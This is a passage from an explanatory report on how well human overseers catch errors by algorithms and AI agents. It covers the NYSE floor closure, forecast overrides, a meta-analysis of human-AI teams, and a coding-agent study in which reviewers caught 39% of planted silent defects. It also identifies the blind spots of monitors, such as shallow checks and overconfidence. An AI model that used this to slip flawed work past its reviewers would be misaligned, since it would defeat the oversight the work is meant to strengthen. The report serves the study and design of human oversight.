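The formula has weaknesses. It treats *p* as fixed, but designers may accept a worse machine because a person is watching, as Uber did when it left emergency braking to its test operator. One enormous loss can also outweigh thousands of ordinary cases, and a firm may never have had one. Finally, the answer can depend on a hit rate that is known only roughly. If an error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the person must catch about half the errors to be useful. A test in which they caught 15 of 25 is too small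 to show whether they do.

### Results with and without people

The most direct test is to remove the people and see what changes. Exchanges rarely do this on purpose, but the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and reopened it on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020).

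Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared shares affected by the closure with similar shares that were not. Markets were in turmoil that spring, so they subtracted the change in the unaffected shares from the change in the affected ones. For example, if pricing errors had risen by 10% in affected shares and 6% in the others, they would have attributed four percentage points of the increase to the closure.

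Without the trading floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors rose by 2 to 6% (University at Buffalo, 2023). Roesch said the floor is valuable because it passes on information in a way that electronic trading cannot, and because clients can give floor brokers some freedom in how to carry out an order.

The pandemic might have affected the two groups differently, although two partial reopenings gave the researchers further comparisons. A larger limitation is that the floor traders were trading and talking to each other, not watching algorithms for faults. The study is therefore good evidence that people can add information a machine lacks, but it provides little evidence about whether they catch the machine's mistakes.

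Managers who override software forecasts do work closer to the monitor's. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust the software's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes helped much less often than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

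Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts seller, where staff could override software that chose what to stock. The overrides cut profit by about 6% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. One plausible reason is that past sales are a weaker guide for such products, so a person's knowledge helps more.

These managers were forecasting sales and choosing stock, not trading, but a trading firm can keep the same kind of record. Each time someone overrides the algorithm, the firm can log what the algorithm would have done and later estimate which choice was better. The estimate is weaker for large orders, because nobody knows how the market would have responded to a trade that did not happen. Small, frequent overrides are worth examining first, since they take up attention and did the least good in the forecasting study.

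A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was more accurate. That fits the inequality, because a person who is less accurate than the AI will often override it wrongly.

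Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved AI that gave advice on a single decision. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect with current agents, which carry out whole tasks. But the effect was in the same direction in the 2026 test of Anthropic's checker, where people added almost nothing to the better of the two.

### How often people spot an agent's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people who oversee an agent's finished work. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

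Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although those groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 misses. Time spent was a better indicator of a miss. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of that difference is the time they took to fix the defects they found.

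| How the check failed | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most people who missed a defect had checked something. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. These results support that claim for general reviews, but a reviewer who tests each requirement can do much better.

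Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They caught 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the improvement. They also caught 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, planted faults increase attention only briefly, and firms should plant them at irregular intervals throughout the year.

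The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been real. Even so, the 39% rate falls between the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers and the 60% for Yan's participants who approved every action. The three tests used different faults, so these rates are a poor basis for comparing the people.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. A firm must choose a standard of fairness before it can count the unfair decisions they catch and miss. It may also need to look at many decisions together, because a single rejected loan can look reasonable even if the system rejects one group too often.

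*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this account into a wider framework. Its conditions for success resemble the four questions in the first section, but they separate whether the relevant information is available from whether the person notices it. In 34 of the 43 misses in the coding experiment, the information was unavailable because the person never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect. A tool that listed the untested requirements would therefore probably help more than a reminder to concentrate.

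Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three standards of success. The least demanding is that a person can take over when the system fails. A stricter one is that the person detects the system's errors, and the strictest is that the person and the system together do better than either alone. A firm should decide which standard it claims to meet, because a trading desk could pass every rehearsal of stopping the system and still not meet the strictest one.

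The paper adds that oversight can take place in real time, through engineers who study the system's results over weeks, or through compliance staff who enforce rules. Applying its template for describing these arrangements to a hiring system exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The framework helps a firm find such gaps, but the paper does not measure whether using it helps people catch more errors, and it lists the evaluation of oversight as an unsolved problem.

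### What catches each kind of fault

A single hit rate can't describe how well a person monitors a system, because people catch some kinds of faults much more often than others. The quality of the evidence also varies by fault, because experiments with planted faults best cover wrong decisions that look plausible, while much of what is known about runaway algorithms comes from a few disasters.

Wang and colleagues examined failed runs in which AI agents made plausible mistakes. They judged that most of these failures could have been caught by an independent checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored, or by software that compared the agents' beliefs with the outside world. The judgment came from a language model's assessment of past runs, and nobody has tested whether these controls would have worked.

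| Kind of fault | What people catch | Evidence | What catches it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gross size error** | They can miss it on the order screen and notice it later, when the position differs from what they expected | Citigroup's 2022 error, a single case | A hard block on the order's total value |
| **Fast runaway** | They may see it at once but stop it too late | Knight's 45 minutes, also a single case | Automatic limits on positions and order rates |
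| **Slow drift** | Very little from individual decisions | Calculation, not experiment | Averages over thousands of decisions |
| **Plausible wrong decision** | 39% of silent code defects, and from 8% to 75% depending on the task | The planted defects of Dissanayake and colleagues | Tests of each requirement, and possibly an independent checker |
| **Deliberate manipulation** | 79% of smuggled items at one European airport but 4% in US body-scanner tests; little from a single trade | Covert tests at airports, and enforcement cases in trading | Searches for patterns across many orders and firms |
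| **Many systems failing together** | The first few, while the rest wait | Waymo's backlog in the 2025 power cut, and manual trading in the 2010 crash | One command that pauses a whole group, safe default actions and coordinated halts |
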